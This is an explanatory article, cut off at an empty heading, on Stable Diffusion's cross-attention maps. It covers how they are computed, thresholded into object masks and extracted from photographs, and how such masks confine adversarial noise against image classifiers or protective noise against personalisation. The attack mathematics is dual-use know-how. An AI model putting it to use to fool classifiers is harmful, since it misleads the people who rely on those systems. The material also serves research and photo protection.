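# Cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion: locating prompt words in an image, and masking adversarial perturbations

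## How does a word in the prompt reach a place in the image?

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that turns a short written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Its developers released the parameters of version 1 in 2022, so anyone with a decent graphics card can run the model and inspect the numbers it computes. These include the outputs of its cross-attention layers, the parts of the network where the text enters the image. For each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of a word), a cross-attention layer computes a grid of weights called a cross-attention map. Each weight measures how much one position in the image draws on that token. When the map for "cat" is shown as a picture, it is usually brightest around the cat.

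Applying a threshold to a cross-attention map turns it into a mask, a rough outline of the prompted object that nobody had to draw. Researchers have used such masks to place adversarial noise, a faint change to a picture that makes a model fail. Some use the noise to attack image classifiers, while others want to help people protect their photographs from generators that would edit or imitate them. How well this can work depends partly on what the attention weights measure. The weights are easy to misread, so this section follows one picture from prompt to pixels.

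### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first passes a prompt, such as "a cat on a mat", to a text encoder. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, this is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI had trained to match captions with images and that the developers of Stable Diffusion left unchanged. The encoder works on sequences of exactly 77 tokens, so a start token goes before the five words, and end and padding tokens fill the remaining places. Most of the tokens for a short prompt are therefore not words; in this example, only 5 of the 77 are. The encoder returns a list of 768 numbers for each token. *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023) gives both dimensions, 77 and 768, for version 1.4.

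The encoder mixes information among tokens, so each token's list can also carry information from other words. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, give the example "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where the token "cat" carries information from "blue" after encoding. Chen, Laina and Vedaldi (2023), in *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance*, found that this mixing also shows up in the image, where the maps of related words partly overlap.

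The picture begins as random noise in a compressed form. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) designed this method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels. Training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days, and much of that effort went into detail that nobody can see. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which combines an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, with a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion version 1, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers per cell, so a 512 × 512 colour image of 786,432 numbers becomes a latent of 16,384. The compression loses some detail, which CompVis lists among the model's limitations.

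The diffusion model itself is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to coarser grids in stages and then enlarges it again. In training, the developers take the latent of a real image, mix in random noise, and adjust the U-Net until it predicts that noise well from the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net. In *Attention Frequency Modulation*, Oh and Park (2026) ran version 1.5 with 50 of these steps, a common setting. At each step the program makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them to tie the picture more closely to the text. After the last step the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

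The layout also depends on the starting noise, not only on the words. Chen and colleagues prompted the model with "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat" from the same starting noise, and the two animals appeared in the same place.

### Queries, keys and values

Inside the U-Net, each attention block has three parts, which *BK-SDM* (2023), a work on smaller versions of Stable Diffusion, lists as self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward network. The text comes in through cross-attention. The formula, as Rombach and colleagues give it, is

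softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the queries, K the keys and V the values. Each is a list of numbers that the layer computes with learned matrices. A query has d numbers and comes from the features at one image position. Each token gives one key, also with d numbers, and one value. To compute QKᵀ, the layer multiplies every query by every key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Each sum is the raw score of one token at one position, and it is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Longer lists tend to give larger sums, and very large scores would put nearly all the weight on a single token, so the layer divides the scores by √d.

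Softmax turns the scaled scores at one position into weights:

weight of token j at position i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled score of token j at position i and the sum runs over all the tokens. The layer uses the weights to average the values, and the average goes into the features at position i. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write M for the whole table of weights, so that Mᵢⱼ is the weight of token j's value at pixel i. They worked on Imagen, a Google model, but the definition is the same for Stable Diffusion. One column of M, folded back into the shape of the image, is the cross-attention map of one token.

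A map therefore shows only part of what the layer does. The keys and queries determine how much a position takes from a token, and the values determine what it takes. A token with a large weight can still change very little if its value is close to zero, and the map does not show the values.

The queries also change at each step of generation, because they are computed from the latent. The text encoder runs only once, so at a given layer "cat" has the same key at all 50 steps. Each map therefore records how a half-finished picture scores against a fixed set of tokens.

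### One position, worked by hand

Suppose there are only three tokens, "start", "cat" and "mat", and that at some position their scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so this position takes roughly a quarter of its blend from "cat". If the score of "cat" rises to 3, its exponential becomes 20.09, the total becomes 28.47, and the weights become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04 (they add up to slightly over 1 because of rounding). The first two rows below repeat these cases, and the other two use different scores.

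| Scores for start, cat, mat | start | cat | mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

When "start" has a score of 4, the weight of "cat" drops from 0.24 to 0.05, although the score of "cat" is still 1. Chen and colleagues describe this as tokens "competing" for a location, since the weights at each location must sum to 1. A dark patch in the map for "cat" can therefore mean either that the position matches "cat" badly or that some other token matches better. In the last row, every score is 5 higher and the weights stay the same. This is a general property of softmax, and Oh and Park use it to explain why raising the scores of all the tokens at a position together cannot steer the model.

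The third row is also the most realistic. Chefer and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion consistently gives the start token a high weight, and *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that it gets the highest weight of all the tokens. The words share what is left, so 0.05 may be the highest weight "cat" gets anywhere in the image. This is one reason people who make masks often set their cut-off as a share of the map's own maximum.

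The weights sum to 1 across tokens at each position, but one token's weights have no fixed sum across positions, so its map isn't a probability distribution over the image. On a 16 × 16 grid, the maps of all 77 tokens together sum to 256, one for each position, and the scores determine each token's share. A token with a weight of 0.24 everywhere would have a map that sums to about 61, while another token's map could be close to zero throughout. Chefer and colleagues point out that the mechanism doesn't guarantee each token a substantial weight in at least one position, and when a subject's token lacks one, the subject is missing from the picture.

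### Which layers, and at what size

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) count 16 cross-attention layers in version 1.4, spread over four grid sizes. The last column of the table shows how much of a 512 × 512 image each grid position represents.

| Grid | Positions | Layers while shrinking | Layers while enlarging | Patch in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 2 | 3 | 8 × 8 |
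| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 2 | 3 | 32 × 32 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 1 (at the turn) | – | 64 × 64 |

*Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* lists the length d of queries and keys as 40 on the finest grid, 80 on the next and 160 at 16 × 16. Each layer runs 8 heads in parallel, and each head is a separate copy of the calculation with its own learned matrices. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation For Free via Cross Attention Control* (He, Salakhutdinov and Kolter, 2023) therefore indexes each weight by head, image position and token. Sixteen layers with 8 heads each produce 128 grids for the word "cat" at every denoising step, or 6,400 over 50 steps. The map of "cat" shown in a figure is an average over some selection of these grids.

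The selection matters because different layers affect different aspects of the image. Voynov and colleagues split the cross-attention layers into a coarse and a fine group and gave each its own prompt. With "green lizard" in the coarse layers and "red cube" in the fine ones, the model drew a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, it drew a green cube. They then generated 8 images for each of 2,000 prompts that combined an object with a style or texture, and compared the weights. The weight on object words, relative to appearance words, was greater on the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids than on the two finer grids. The layers that respond most to the object therefore have the largest patches, and a mask made from them has edges no finer than 32 pixels before any smoothing or refinement.

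Even with a sensible selection, the resulting map is a by-product of image generation, since the weights were not trained to outline objects. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the maps as a useful signal for attribution, but explicitly not as ground-truth object masks.

### Self-attention, and the tokens that are not words

Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys and values also come from the image. Each weight measures how much one image position draws on another. On the finest grid, self-attention has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million, while cross-attention, with 77 tokens, has about 315,000. Both kinds of attention operate at all four grid sizes. *One-to-More* (2026), a paper on generating images of defective objects, says that self-attention preserves structure and boundaries and cross-attention brings in the text.

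Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, tested what information each kind of map contains. They generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in a park, extracted the maps, and trained a small classifier to name the animal from a map alone. For the five animals in their main results, accuracy averaged across layers was 93 to 98 per cent with the cross-attention map of the animal word, and 36 to 59 per cent with self-attention maps. For colours, accuracy with self-attention maps was only 0 to 19 per cent. The leading component of the self-attention map for a white horse showed the horse's contour clearly. A self-attention map seems to contain an animal's outline but little about its colour, as one would expect of weights that link image positions to each other. Several methods for making masks therefore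 combine the two kinds of map, taking the object from cross-attention and the edges from self-attention.

The start and padding tokens have maps too. Chen and colleagues found that the padding maps cover the salient things in the picture, typically all the prompted objects together, while the start token's map emphasises the background. These maps don't show whether the padding tokens affect the picture. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that replacing a prompt's padding tokens with tokens from an empty prompt hardly changed the images in Stable Diffusion 2. The paper suggests that because the text encoder was frozen during training, it never learned to put information useful for drawing into the padding tokens. Version 1 also has a frozen encoder, so the same may hold there, though the paper did not test it.

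The description above applies to models with cross-attention, which include Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a later model from Black Forest Labs, process text and image tokens in one joint attention, so the text representations change along with the image. One can still extract a grid of weights for a word from these models, but the word's representation is no longer the fixed output of the text encoder. Results about Stable Diffusion 1 maps therefore need checking before they are applied to these models.

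### Noise that makes a model fail

An image classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture that makes the label come out wrong, while a person still sees the same cat. Write x for the image, y for its true label, δ for the change and L for the classifier's error. The attacker looks for

the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

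The limit ε is the noise budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 12/255 a value of 100 can become anything from 88 to 112. The standard method is to compute how the error responds to each pixel value, move every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, cut back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. Multiplying δ by a mask keeps the change inside the marked region.

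This calculation requires access to the classifier's internals, which an attacker often lacks. The attacker then computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available and applies it to the target. Success against models other than the surrogate is called transfer. The success rate is usually lower on those models than on the surrogate, sometimes far lower, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the surrogate and which was the target.

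Unrestricted attacks have no pixel budget. The attacker encodes the photograph as a latent and runs the sampler backwards to find a noisy latent that reproduces the photograph (DDIM inversion). The attacker then changes that noisy latent slightly, instead of adding noise to the photograph, and generates the picture again. Some pixels may change by much more than 12/255, giving the fur a different texture or the wall a different shade, and the picture may still look like an ordinary photograph. Since the U-Net has to run anyway, the cross-attention maps take almost no extra computation. But no fixed limit keeps the new picture close to the old one, so the attacker has to add terms to the calculation that are meant to keep it close, and then measure whether they worked.

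A protective perturbation uses the same mathematics to protect the person in a photograph. The owner adds noise before publishing the photograph, and the noise should make an image generator fail. It guards against two threats. One is direct editing, where somebody gives Stable Diffusion a single photograph and asks for changes. The other is personalisation, where somebody uses a few photographs to teach the generator a particular person or object, represented by a rare or new token. Liu and colleagues describe the two best-known personalisation methods. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent the new token, while DreamBooth retrains the diffusion model itself. Both need only a few images, and the test sets that Voynov and colleagues used had 4 to 6 per concept. Textual Inversion uses the ordinary training objective, predicting the noise in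 noisy versions of the photographs, and DreamBooth essentially does too. Protective noise can make this prediction harder, or push the photograph's latent towards that of an unrelated image, so that the generator learns a distorted face or a pattern of texture.

The owner of a photograph is in a weaker position than someone attacking a classifier, who can try again if the first picture fails. The owner publishes once, without knowing which generator somebody will use on the photograph or what they will do to it first.

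Four measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target model gets wrong. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel error between two images in decibels, and a higher value means the images are closer. LPIPS compares two images using features from a trained network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel error does, and lower means closer. FID compares two sets of images using the statistics of such features, and lower means closer. Because FID summarises each set as a Gaussian distribution, *Padding Tone* uses a related measure for small samples instead.

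For protective noise, whether a high or low score on FID and similar measures is better can depend on which images are scored, because the owner wants the published photograph to look good and anything a misuser generates from it to look bad. Masking the noise also raises PSNR because fewer pixels change. Noise of 12 units on every pixel value gives a PSNR of about 26.5 decibels, and the same noise on a quarter of the image gives about 32.6, even if that quarter contains the face that viewers look at.

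## How are the maps collected and turned into a mask?

A 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1 computes 6,400 small grids of weights for the word "cat". Anyone who wants to keep adversarial noise on the cat needs a single grid, as large as the picture, that marks where the cat is. Most published recipes are variations on six steps:

1. Record the weights. At every denoising step, the program copies the softmax weights of each cross-attention layer and head. It takes them from the prediction made with the prompt, because the prediction without a prompt has no token for "cat".
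2. Pick the token's slice. The recorded table has one column for each of the 77 tokens. The start token has number 0, so in "a cat on a mat" the column for "cat" is number 2.
3. Upscale. Fold each column back into a square and enlarge all the squares to a common size, usually that of the latent or the picture.
4. Sum or average the enlarged grids over heads, layers and steps.
5. Normalise, for example by dividing every value by the largest one.
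6. Threshold. Positions at or above some cut-off become 1 and the rest become 0.

Step 5 leaves a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, and step 6 turns it into a hard one.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, wrote this procedure down as two formulas. DAAM stands for diffusion attentive attribution maps. The soft map for word k is

D_k[x, y] = Σ F̃_{t,l,h,k}[x, y]

where F is the weight of word k at one position, and the sum runs over all denoising steps t, all layers l in both halves of the U-Net and all heads h. The tilde means that bicubic interpolation, a smooth way of enlarging a grid, has first brought each grid to the size of the image. The hard map is

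1 if D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max D_k, and 0 otherwise

with τ between 0 and 1. Comparing a value with τ times the maximum gives the same answer as dividing by the maximum first, so the second formula includes the normalisation. Tang and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 30 denoising steps. They tried τ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.4 came out best or nearly best against outlines drawn by hand.

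Copying the attention weights avoids the problems with two other ways of finding the pixels that a word influences. Gradient methods would need a backward pass through the network for every pixel, over all the steps. The other way is to change the input slightly and see how the picture changes, but in pilot experiments even minor changes gave a very different picture.

Collecting the maps slows down image generation, though. The fast attention code in current software never writes out the full table of weights, so a program that needs the table has to use slower code. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) timed both versions in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, using one graphics card, 28 steps and pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Stable Diffusion 1 took 5.0 seconds with the fast code and 12.7 with the slow code. Recording only the cross-attention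 should add less time, since self-attention, which has much larger tables, can still use the fast code.

Memory is easier to save, because a program can keep a running total instead of storing every weight. In version 1, the weights of all heads, layers and tokens come to about 16.6 million numbers per step. The usual ways of enlarging a grid are linear, so adding up all the grids of each size first and then enlarging the four totals gives the same result as enlarging all 6,400 grids.

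### Layers, heads and steps

The formula for the soft map gives every grid equal weight. To test this, Tang and colleagues restricted the sum to the first or last few steps, and then to the coarsest or finest layers. Every step and every layer size seemed to improve the masks.

*Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is more selective, using only the layers whose grids have a quarter of the latent's height and width. For a 512-pixel picture these are the 16 × 16 grids, which are among those Voynov and colleagues found most responsive to object words. *Diffusion Model is Secretly a Training-free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmenter* (2023) reports that the small grids locate an object precisely while the large ones contain more of its detail, and it adds up the layers with a different weight for each.

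Averaging over heads matters because a single head may mark only part of the object. *Seg4Diff* (2025), which studies Stable Diffusion 3, shows heads that mark the ears or the legs of a bear, while the average over heads covers the whole animal. Keeping only a few heads to get a cleaner map could therefore miss parts of the object.

The quality of a mask depends on how much noise the latent still contains at the denoising step where the maps are collected. *AttenCraft* (2024), a method for teaching a generator several objects at once, compares masks of a cat made at different noise levels, on Stable Diffusion's scale from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise). The maps showed a clear outline below 400, but above 600 they were blurry and the masks no longer covered the whole cat. Level 0 gave a worse mask than level 200, although its maps looked clear and informative. The paper recommends picking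 a level at random between 0 and 300. Tang and colleagues added up maps from many steps, which is consistent with these results because a blurry map can still contribute to a sum even if it makes a poor mask alone.

Sometimes the mask is needed before the picture is finished. The method of Hu and colleagues removes noise more slowly from the prompted objects than from the background, so it makes a new mask at each step from that step's maps. The early masks are rough, and later ones follow the objects more closely as the picture becomes clearer. For comparison, they also tested a fixed mask, averaged over an ordinary run from the same starting noise. A vision-language model scored how well the pictures matched their prompts, from 0 to 9. The average was 4.94 for the unmodified model, 5.26 with the fixed mask and 5.52 with the updated one. The fixed mask gave about half the gain even though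 it fit only roughly, since it came from a slightly different picture. An imprecise mask probably does less harm when it only slows denoising than when every marked pixel receives noise.

### Where to cut

Suppose the soft map for "cat" has only 16 positions, and the cat really occupies the six cells in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
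| Row 2 | 0.04 | **0.10** | **0.12** | **0.05** |
| Row 3 | 0.04 | **0.09** | **0.11** | **0.03** |
| Row 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The maximum is 0.12, so τ = 0.3 puts the cut-off at 0.036. Eight cells pass, and five of them are on the cat. The mask and the cat together cover nine cells, so the overlap (intersection over union) is 5/9, or 0.56. With τ = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.048, the three cells outside the cat drop out, and the overlap rises to 5/6. With τ = 0.5 the mask also loses the cell with value 0.05, perhaps the cat's tail, and the overlap falls to 4/6.

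| Rule | Cut-off | Cells kept | Of these, on the cat | Overlap | Cells kept if every value is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.3 | 0.036 | 8 | 5 | 0.56 | 8 |
| τ = 0.4 | 0.048 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.060 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Above the map's mean | 0.049 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Otsu's method | between 0.05 and 0.09 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Above 0.02, fixed | 0.020 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0 |

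The last column shows why most people avoid fixed cut-offs. Dividing the map by ten leaves its pattern unchanged, and every rule that sets its cut-off from the map's own values gives the same mask. But the fixed cut-off of 0.02 keeps 12 cells before the division and none after it. A map's scale can easily shift between prompts, because the other tokens compete for the same weight.

Hu and colleagues use the mean as their cut-off. Otsu's method, an old technique for separating dark from light in grey images, tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one that puts the averages of the two groups furthest apart, allowing for the size of each group. *ObjectComposer* (Helbling, Montoya and Chau, 2023) uses it to get a mask for each object without a hand-picked τ. Here it keeps four cells, because the biggest gap in the values lies between 0.05 and 0.09. An automatic rule like this uses only the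 values, so the boundary of the mask may not match the edge of the cat.

Two papers that both report "a threshold of 0.4" may be using different masks, because the cut-off depends on how the map is normalised. Many programs use min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.4 on the rescaled map corresponds to 0.06 on the original map and keeps four cells, whereas τ = 0.4 in the DAAM formula keeps five.

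Relative rules never produce an empty mask, a weakness the table doesn't show. Some position always holds the maximum, so the map for "cat" yields a mask even if the model didn't draw a cat. A fixed cut-off could leave the mask empty in that case. Anyone who applies relative masks automatically to thousands of pictures needs a separate check that the object is there.

*Dataset Diffusion* (2023), which generates training pictures together with their outlines, uses two cut-offs. Values below the lower one count as certain background, values above the higher one count as certain object, and values between them are undecided. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 of the maximum, the map above has four certain object cells, all on the cat, and four undecided cells, one of them on the cat. The cat's sixth cell, with a value of 0.03, wrongly counts as certain background.

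Self-attention may be able to rescue that cell. The same paper multiplies the cross-attention map by the self-attention weights:

new value at position i = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ Cⱼ

where C is the map for the word and Sᵢⱼ measures how much position i draws on position j. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, mostly over positions that resemble position i. Suppose the neglected cell draws half on itself and half, in equal parts, on the four brightest cells, because all five contain the same fur. Its value rises from 0.03 to about 0.07, enough to pass at τ = 0.5. The paper also applies the multiplication repeatedly, and shows results for one, two and four rounds. Each round spreads the weight further, which helps with the dull parts of an object but could also carry weight onto a neighbour with similar fur.

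### Soft masks, enlargement and names of several words

An attacker who multiplies the noise by a mask must choose between a soft mask and a hard one. With the map above divided by its maximum and a noise budget of 12 units, the soft mask allows all 12 units in the brightest cell, 5 in the cell with 0.05, and 2 in each corner cell, even though the corners are not on the cat. The hard mask with τ = 0.4 allows 12 units in each of five cells and none in the others. The soft mask therefore weakens the noise on the dimmer parts of the object and lets some noise fall outside it. It suits calculations that need graded values. For instance, *Toward Scene Graph and Layout Guided Complex 3D Scene Generation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) penalises the squared difference between an object's rendered silhouette and the cross-attention map of its word, which keeps the parts of two touching objects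 apart.

The position of the mask's edge depends on how the map is enlarged. Suppose two neighbouring cells of a 16 × 16 grid have the values 0.12 and 0.04, and the cut-off τ is 0.048. In a 512-pixel picture, the centres of the cells are 32 pixels apart. Nearest-neighbour enlargement fills each cell's block with a single value, so the mask ends at the block's edge, 16 pixels from the centre of the higher-valued cell. With bilinear enlargement, the value falls evenly from one centre to the next and reaches 0.048 after about 29 pixels, so the mask extends 13 pixels further. At a cut-off of 0.08, halfway between the two values, both methods would put the edge in the same place. A low τ combined with smooth enlargement therefore gives a larger mask. Thresholding before enlarging gives a blocky one.

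Interpolation cannot add detail that the coarse grid lacks. To get finer outlines, *EmerDiff* (2024) starts from regions on a 16 × 16 grid. It adds a constant to the features inside one region during denoising and uses the resulting changes in the picture to decide which pixels belong to that region. This requires extra runs of the U-Net, while bilinear enlargement takes almost no computation.

Many objects have names of more than one token, such as "teddy bear", and a prompt may mention several objects that all belong in the mask. *Seg4Diff* averages the maps of the tokens in a name before making the mask. Hu and colleagues threshold each object token's map separately and take the union. The two methods can give different masks. Suppose the weights of "teddy" are 0.10 at the toy's head and 0.02 at its body, and those of "bear" are 0.01 and 0.03. With τ = 0.5, the map for "teddy" marks the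 head and the map for "bear" marks the body, so the union contains both. The averages are 0.055 and 0.025, so the cut-off is 0.0275 and the body is left out. The union keeps the positions marked by a word whose weights are small overall, but it also keeps the stray cells of every word.

*MMDiff* (2026) notes that averaging the maps over all the tokens of a prompt, including articles, prepositions and punctuation, blurs the location.

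### Maps for a photograph

So far the model has been drawing the picture itself, so the prompt and the latents were already there. A photograph comes with neither. The quickest solution is to encode the photograph as a latent, add noise part of the way, and run the U-Net on it once or a few times. *Diffusion Model is Secretly a Training-free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmenter* uses

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

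where z is the photograph's latent, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. At α_t = 0.64, for instance, the U-Net receives 0.8 times the photograph's latent plus 0.6 times the noise. The photograph is still in there, so the maps refer to it directly. They also depend somewhat on the noise that happened to be drawn, and averaging over several draws should steady them. *Seg4Diff* does much the same with Stable Diffusion 3, at step 8 of 28.

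The alternative is DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from the photograph. One ordinary step of the DDIM sampler computes

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_t) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_t

where ε_t is now the noise that the U-Net predicts from z_t. The fraction is an estimate of the clean latent, and the last term puts back slightly less noise than before. To go backwards, one solves the equation for z_t. But the solution contains ε_t, which the U-Net can only predict once it has z_t. As *Uniform Attention Maps* (2024) explains, the usual way out is to use the prediction from the neighbouring, cleaner latent z_{t−1} instead. Each step is then slightly off, and the errors can build up over the run.

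The damage to the mask depends on when the program records the maps. On the way from the photograph to the noise, the first latents are still close to the photograph. On the way back, the maps describe the picture the model is generating, which may differ from the photograph. If the cat in that picture is one cell further left on the 16 × 16 grid, the mask lands 32 pixels to the left of the cat in the photograph. *StyleDiffusion* (2023) finds DDIM reconstruction too inaccurate for editing but its attention maps satisfactory, and supports this with example maps. This is plausible because a reconstruction can get the cat's fur wrong and still put the cat in the right place.

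Null-text inversion refines the DDIM result by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt at every step until the sampler closely reproduces the photograph. Helbling and colleagues store the cross-attention maps during this process and average them over time. They say that the picture could come from any source, but they tested only pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from the prompt, not photographs with uncertain captions. *EmerDiff* uses an inversion based on DDPM, the random counterpart of DDIM. This inversion stores the noise of each step, which guarantees an exact reconstruction.

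How much of this work is worth doing depends on the purpose. Unrestricted attacks on classifiers regenerate the photograph, so they need a good inversion whether or not they use a mask. Someone who perturbs the pixels directly only needs to know where the cat is, and noising the latent partway is probably enough for that.

Both routes need a caption. According to *FA-Seg* (2025), inversion with text works only if the text fits the photograph, and even then the reconstruction is prone to error. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), which edits photographs to explain image classifiers' decisions, starts from "an image of a" followed by the class name and uses a captioning model to add details. It then uses the cross-attention maps to choose points on the object and passes these to a segmentation model, which draws the outline. The map can be rough as long as the points land on the object.

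A wrong caption can also spoil the maps directly. If the caption contains "dog" but the photograph shows a cat, the map for "dog" still has a maximum, and a relative threshold will mark something. Leaving a word out of the caption can also enlarge the mask for another word. For example, if the scaled scores of "start", "cat" and "mat" at a position on the mat are 2, 1 and 3, the weight of "cat" there is 0.09. Without "mat" in the caption, and with the other scores unchanged, that weight triples to 0.27. On the cat itself, where the scores are 2, 3 and 0, the weight of "cat" rises only from 0.71 to 0.73. With τ = 0.3, the cut-off therefore rises only from 0.21 to 0.22, so the shorter caption puts the mat into the mask for the cat.

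*Seg4Diff* avoids using a threshold by listing everything in the picture, as in "car mountain sky water", and assigning each position to the class with the highest value. In its experiments, the list came from the dataset's correct labels. The owner of a photograph would have to write the list or rely on a captioning model.

Sometimes the caption describes the picture well but doesn't contain the word whose map is needed. *Dataset Diffusion* computes the maps from a separate prompt made of the class words, because some of its captions say "bike" where the label is "bicycle". *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (2024) generalizes this. One prompt guides the picture, and the keys of any other words can be matched against the same queries to get maps for those words. The extra words don't change the picture because they are used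 only to compute the maps.

### Generators without a cross-attention layer

The transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which every image or text token can draw on every other, so they have no separate cross-attention layer from which to copy a map. Shin and colleagues give the sizes for the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3 at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. There are 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens, 77 from CLIP encoders and 256 from T5, a larger text encoder. Each head therefore has a table of 4,429 × 4,429 weights, which divides into four blocks:

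| | Image keys | Text keys |
|---|---|---|
| Image queries | 4,096 × 4,096, similar to self-attention | 4,096 × 333, similar to cross-attention |
| Text queries | 333 × 4,096 | 333 × 333 |

The block at the top right contains the maps. Hu and colleagues extract it by taking the first 4,096 rows and the last 333 columns. The column for "cat" is then folded into a 64 × 64 square, as before. All the transformer blocks have the same grid, so the maps don't need resizing, and each position covers only 16 × 16 pixels.

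FLUX puts the text first, so its maps are in the last rows and the first columns. A program written for Stable Diffusion 3 would run on FLUX without an error but return mostly image-to-image weights. Papers also use different names for the block with image queries and text keys. *Seg4Diff* calls it "image-to-text" and *DCEdit* (2025), an editing method for FLUX, calls it "visual-to-text", while Shin and colleagues call it "text-to-image" because information flows from the text into the image.

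The scale of the weights changes too. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that in joint attention the weights at each position sum to 1 over text and image tokens together, so the text's share is generally below 1. If the exponentiated scores of the image keys add up to the same total as those of the text keys, every text weight is half what it would be in a cross-attention layer. A fixed cut-off tuned on Stable Diffusion 1 therefore has a different effect here. A relative threshold cancels the change if the text's share is the same at every position. If the share varies, the pattern of the map changes as well, and no single τ can undo that.

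The block at the bottom left, with text queries and image keys, also links words to places, but Shin and colleagues found it less useful. In that block, the weights of one word sum to at most 1 over the whole image. If the cat fills a quarter of the picture, the weights at its 1,024 positions can't average more than about 0.001. With image queries, each position has its own total, so "cat" can have a high weight at all 1,024.

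There is less agreement about which blocks to use in transformers than in the U-Net. Hu and colleagues average over all of them. *Seg4Diff* uses only the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, which gave the best outlines in its tests. Shin and colleagues found that larger models produced noisier maps, and that very early and late blocks were noisy in every model. They ranked the blocks on 100 prompts by how well the maps matched outlines from Grounded SAM2, a segmentation system, and kept the best five for each model. No person drew the outlines, so the ranking depends on Grounded SAM2 being right. They also blurred the maps slightly, which smoothed the edges and changed the ranking in the larger models. Using only five blocks also lets all the others keep the fast attention code.

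Maps for words outside the prompt require more care than in a U-Net, because the text representations are updated from block to block. *MMDiff* adds extra tokens, such as "object" and "background", that attend to the image without the image attending to them, so the generated picture doesn't change. It then compares the attention layer's outputs for these tokens with its outputs for the image positions, instead of comparing queries with keys. The result looks like an attention map and can be thresholded the same way, but its values are similarities, which don't sum to 1 across tokens or image positions.

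## How closely do the maps match the objects in the image?

A mask made from a cross-attention map can miss part of the cat or include some of the mat. Researchers measure these errors by comparing the masks with outlines made by people or other models. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which averages the overlap from the 16-cell example over many masks or classes of object. Most papers give it as a percentage, so 0.65 becomes 65.

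Very different masks can have a score of 65. A mask the same size as the object gets this score when it covers about 79 per cent of the object and the other 21 per cent of the mask lies outside. A mask that stays inside the object and covers 65 per cent of it gets the same score, as does one that covers the whole object plus an area of background about half the object's size. If the mask is meant to keep noise off the background, the one that stays inside the object does so, but the oversized one allows noise on the background it covers. Published scores rarely show which kind of error a method makes.

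### Hand-drawn outlines

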